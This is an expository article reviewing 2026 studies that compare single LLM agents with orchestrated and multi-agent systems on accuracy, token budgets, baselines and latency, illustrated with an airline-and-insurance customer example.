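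Kim and colleagues estimate that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not ratios of wrong answers. Over the financial, web, workplace and Minecraft tasks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, separate agents 63.0% and orchestrated agents 53.7%. An orchestrator therefore prevented most of the harm from combining unchecked outputs, but it did not beat a single agent on average. The amplification estimate did not significantly predict scores on its own.

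When Kim and colleagues tested the equation on configurations they had left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation, using only the model's general ability and the number of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added almost nothing. This may be because Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement the same coordination values for every task, so the measures can't reflect any difference between tasks in how hard coordination was.

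The full equation was better at ranking the arrangements than at predicting their scores. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% by chance. But those configurations came from the same sets of tasks as the rest, so a developer would still need to run the comparison for a new kind of task, such as answering airline customers.

The budgets in this study were not fully equal either. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and describe the reasoning tokens as matched, but they also report that the multi-agent systems used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. An orchestrated run took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. The orchestrator therefore used more tokens and turns to reach about the same average score as the single agent.

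Developers who use an orchestrator may benefit more from strong specialists than from a strong orchestrator. In a small test on web research, teams with strong specialists and a weak orchestrator beat teams with weak specialists and a strong orchestrator in all three model families.

### Results with equal or larger single-agent budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts. They strictly matched one resource, the number of tokens a system may use for reasoning before it answers. The five designs were a planner with a chain of workers, parallel subtasks, specialised roles, debate, and a judge choosing among independent answers.

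With a budget of 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% over four models and two datasets, and debate, the best multi-agent design, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. Tran and Kiela discount that result because a model can hardly reason in 100 tokens. At every budget above 100 tokens, they found that the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

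They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. Messages written from C can't reveal more about the answer than C does. Anyone who can answer from the messages could also answer from C, by first writing the same messages.

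The theorem assumes that an agent makes perfect use of what it reads. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered prompts, so a team that filters the material first might do better than one agent, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. This implies that the case for splitting up a task should weaken as models get better at using the information in long prompts, rather than just accepting longer ones.

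Systems with equal budgets also don't necessarily use them equally. When Gemini 2.5 worked as a single agent, its visible reasoning stopped well short of its budget. The multi-agent designs produced more visible reasoning because they made several calls. Telling the single agent to identify and compare interpretations of the question before answering improved its results, mainly with Gemini.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design their own multi-agent arrangements with a single model that answered five times and took a vote. The tests used four models on science questions, advanced mathematics, software repair and web research. The vote usually matched or beat the six systems, some of which cost about ten times as much. The main exception was mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where using several agents helped.

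Many of the elaborate designs did little more than vote. In one system, the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. Another system produced 14 final designs, half of which only ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. Specialised roles did not help in the case that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined, where a team of plain assistants scored 54.4% and a team of experts scored 53.4%.

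Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine published studies to see how much their conclusions depended on the baseline. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the baseline was allowed several attempts. Against baselines with several attempts or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

This average covers only the nine selected studies, six of which were sceptical audits, and doesn't measure how often orchestration works in general. The nine include the studies by Kim, by Tran and Kiela, and by Jwalapuram, and Choi and colleagues' comparison of voting with debate, so the average doesn't independently confirm their results.

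Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 academic questions. A two-layer Mixture-of-Agents scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens. Debate scored 1.5 points below voting, with an uncertainty range from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. These results rule out a large advantage for debate in this setting, but a test of one small model is weak evidence about current large ones.

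### Where the extra calls paid off

Some single agents use a larger budget poorly. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,514 questions that required searching files, databases, documents and the web. In the orchestrated version, a planner without tools delegated work to specialists, and a verifier accepted their results or sent them back. The single agent had the same tools and could also plan and correct itself.

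GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using a tool, although its instructions told it to compute answers from the data. GPT-5.4 answered 24% without one. For these two models, orchestration raised accuracy by an average of 22.8 points at four times the cost. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 58.1%.

Sourati and colleagues tested whether a bigger budget could explain the orchestrated version's advantage. They required the single GPT-5.5 agent either to act before answering or to make as many calls as the orchestrated version. Neither change closed more than 37% of the gap. The single agent took one action, then repeated its earlier answer. The orchestrated version did better because the planner asked for evidence and the specialists had to return it.

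GPT-5.4 runs without a reasoning step by default. Sourati and colleagues switched reasoning on for two benchmarks, which raised its accuracy on them by about 35 points at about the same cost as orchestration. On both benchmarks, the model did better with reasoning than with any combination of orchestration and the study's other two techniques. More reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.5.

The three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, already looked at the data in almost every run. Orchestration lowered their accuracy by 5 points and cost 1.7 times as much. The verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers, but it could also be too strict. When asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud, Astra by itself found the right answer in four calls. With orchestration, the verifier rejected a table because its label was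 "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls the system reported that the answer could not be determined.

Orchestration raised GPT-5.5's score to 58.1%, but this was still more than 10 points below what Opus 5.5 (68.8%) and Astra (69.6%) scored alone. Developers who can switch models therefore have reason to try that before orchestration.

Wu and Lu report a clearer gain with much smaller models. They trained a planner to split a task into parts and choose how many agents should work on each, while a separate matcher picks the agents. Their system averaged 51.5% across eight benchmarks, with 5.35 calls to the working agents per task. Running all the models in parallel and combining their answers scored 46.0% with seven calls. The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, because some calls are much longer than others.

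The best single model scored 39.2%, but it made only one call, so we can learn little from this comparison about performance on equal budgets. It was also unusually weak on one benchmark, GAIA, where it scored 6.1%, while even an untrained planner that used the same pool of models scored 26.7%.

Most of the improvement came from splitting the task and choosing a suitable agent, and very little from having agents work together. When Wu and Lu kept the trained planner's task splits but gave each part to one agent, the score was still 50.4%, with only 1.68 calls to the working agents. Teamwork added 1.1 points but more than tripled the number of calls. These counts exclude the planner's own work. Even so, an orchestrator that splits requests well and sends each part to one good specialist may get most of the benefit with far fewer calls.

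In a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, a hand-designed system scored 96.5% with GPT-5, compared with 57.0% for a vote of five at a similar cost. The researchers wrote 588 test problems with tables of share prices and lists of investors' trades. The task was to work out when each investor could reach a target profit or loss, then name the winner. In the hand-designed system, one agent turned the problem into a fixed structure. Ordinary code then sent separate agents to extract each investor's data and do the calculations, and compared the results.

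The agents may not account for all of the improvement, because code coordinated the work and chose the winner, and the voting baseline had no such help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore classes this as a comparison with unequal tools. Giving a single agent the same code would make the comparison fairer. The design also didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in finding the data and calculating.

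### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation, the automatic systems that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested were 0.7 points behind a single attempt but 4.1 points behind a vote of five. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, two rounds of ordinary debate beat a single attempt but lost to a vote, so reporting only the first comparison would have made debate look worthwhile.

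The tasks differ too. Financial research splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time, while each step in Minecraft depends on the last. Tran and Kiela's questions and the fixed customer-service procedures that worked better in one prompt also form chains, where an early mistake or omission affects everything after it.

The remaining differences depend on what the single agent does wrong. A vote can correct random mistakes but not ones that every attempt repeats. If an agent doesn't look anything up, something has to make it do so, and for GPT-5.5 an orchestrator did this better than a larger budget. A planner and a verifier add little to a strong agent that already checks its sources, and their mistakes can make its results worse. Self-MoA also fits this pattern, since combining several answers from one strong model beat combining answers from a mix that included weaker models.

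A developer could therefore read a sample of the single agent's failures before building anything. Sourati and colleagues found that 10 to 50 runs were enough to identify most models' habits, although GPT-5.4 remained hard to classify.

### The customer waits for the slowest agent

Suppose an orchestrator takes 2 seconds to plan, sends questions to three bots at once, and takes 3 seconds to merge their replies. If the bots need 3, 4 and 12 seconds, the customer waits 2 + 12 + 3 = 17 seconds, and speeding up the two faster bots would not shorten that. Without the slowest bot, the wait would be 9 seconds.

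Consulting more agents makes a long wait more likely. If each agent replies within five seconds 95% of the time, and their delays are independent, two agents will both reply that quickly about 90% of the time, and ten will all do so only about 60% of the time. Average response times don't show this problem, so a developer should also measure how long the slowest requests take.

The request above takes 17 seconds but involves 24 seconds of work, because the bots run at the same time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to state whether they report the total time of all the calls or the time until the answer is ready.

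A vote can be quicker than an orchestrator that uses the same number of tokens. The attempts can all run at once, and a program can count the results almost instantly. An orchestrator has to plan before it consults any agents, and it can't finish merging until it has the replies it needs. It saves time only when the work is long enough to divide among agents, as in the research tasks where Anthropic's parallel subagents cut the time by up to 90%.

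An orchestrator needs a time limit for bots that don't respond, and the same limit caps this wait. The orchestrator can answer without a bot that would only have suggested another hotel, but if no bot has checked the customer's policy, it must tell her so.

### When no single agent can hold everything

In all these comparisons, researchers could give one agent everything the team had. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all the agents receive the same information, their messages can't add any information about the answer, though the agents may still reason better together.

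The traveller's case has no single-agent baseline because no one agent can read both her booking and her insurance policy. Tran and Kiela's theorem doesn't favour either bot, since neither can read the full context C. Comparing the orchestrator with the airline's bot alone would be too easy a test, because that bot can't answer the insurance question at any budget.

A more useful baseline is the simplest system that can reach both bots, one that asks each a single question and combines the replies with one model call or a few lines of code. Debate, extra reviewers and repeated planning would have to improve on that system enough to justify their cost and delay.

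The developer can also use invented bookings and policies to measure how much information gets lost between the bots and the final answer. One test agent holds both records, while the orchestrator consults two stand-in bots that hold one each. The difference between the test agent's score and the orchestrator's shows the loss.

That loss can be large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose between four candidates. All five saw the same four clues, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further clues, which favoured the right one.

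| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of five, each with only its own clues | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Debate between the five | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| One agent with all the clues | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate did better than voting but worse than a random guess, which would be right 25% of the time. Every agent mentioned all of its own clues in only 6% of cases. The agents mostly repeated the wrong choice that their shared clues suggested.

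The model was small and the puzzle was built to mislead, so stronger agents might share more. An orchestrator can also avoid this failure by asking the bots for facts rather than opinions. It can ask the airline's bot for the connection time and the insurer's bot for the exact condition, then give both to one model that applies the rule.
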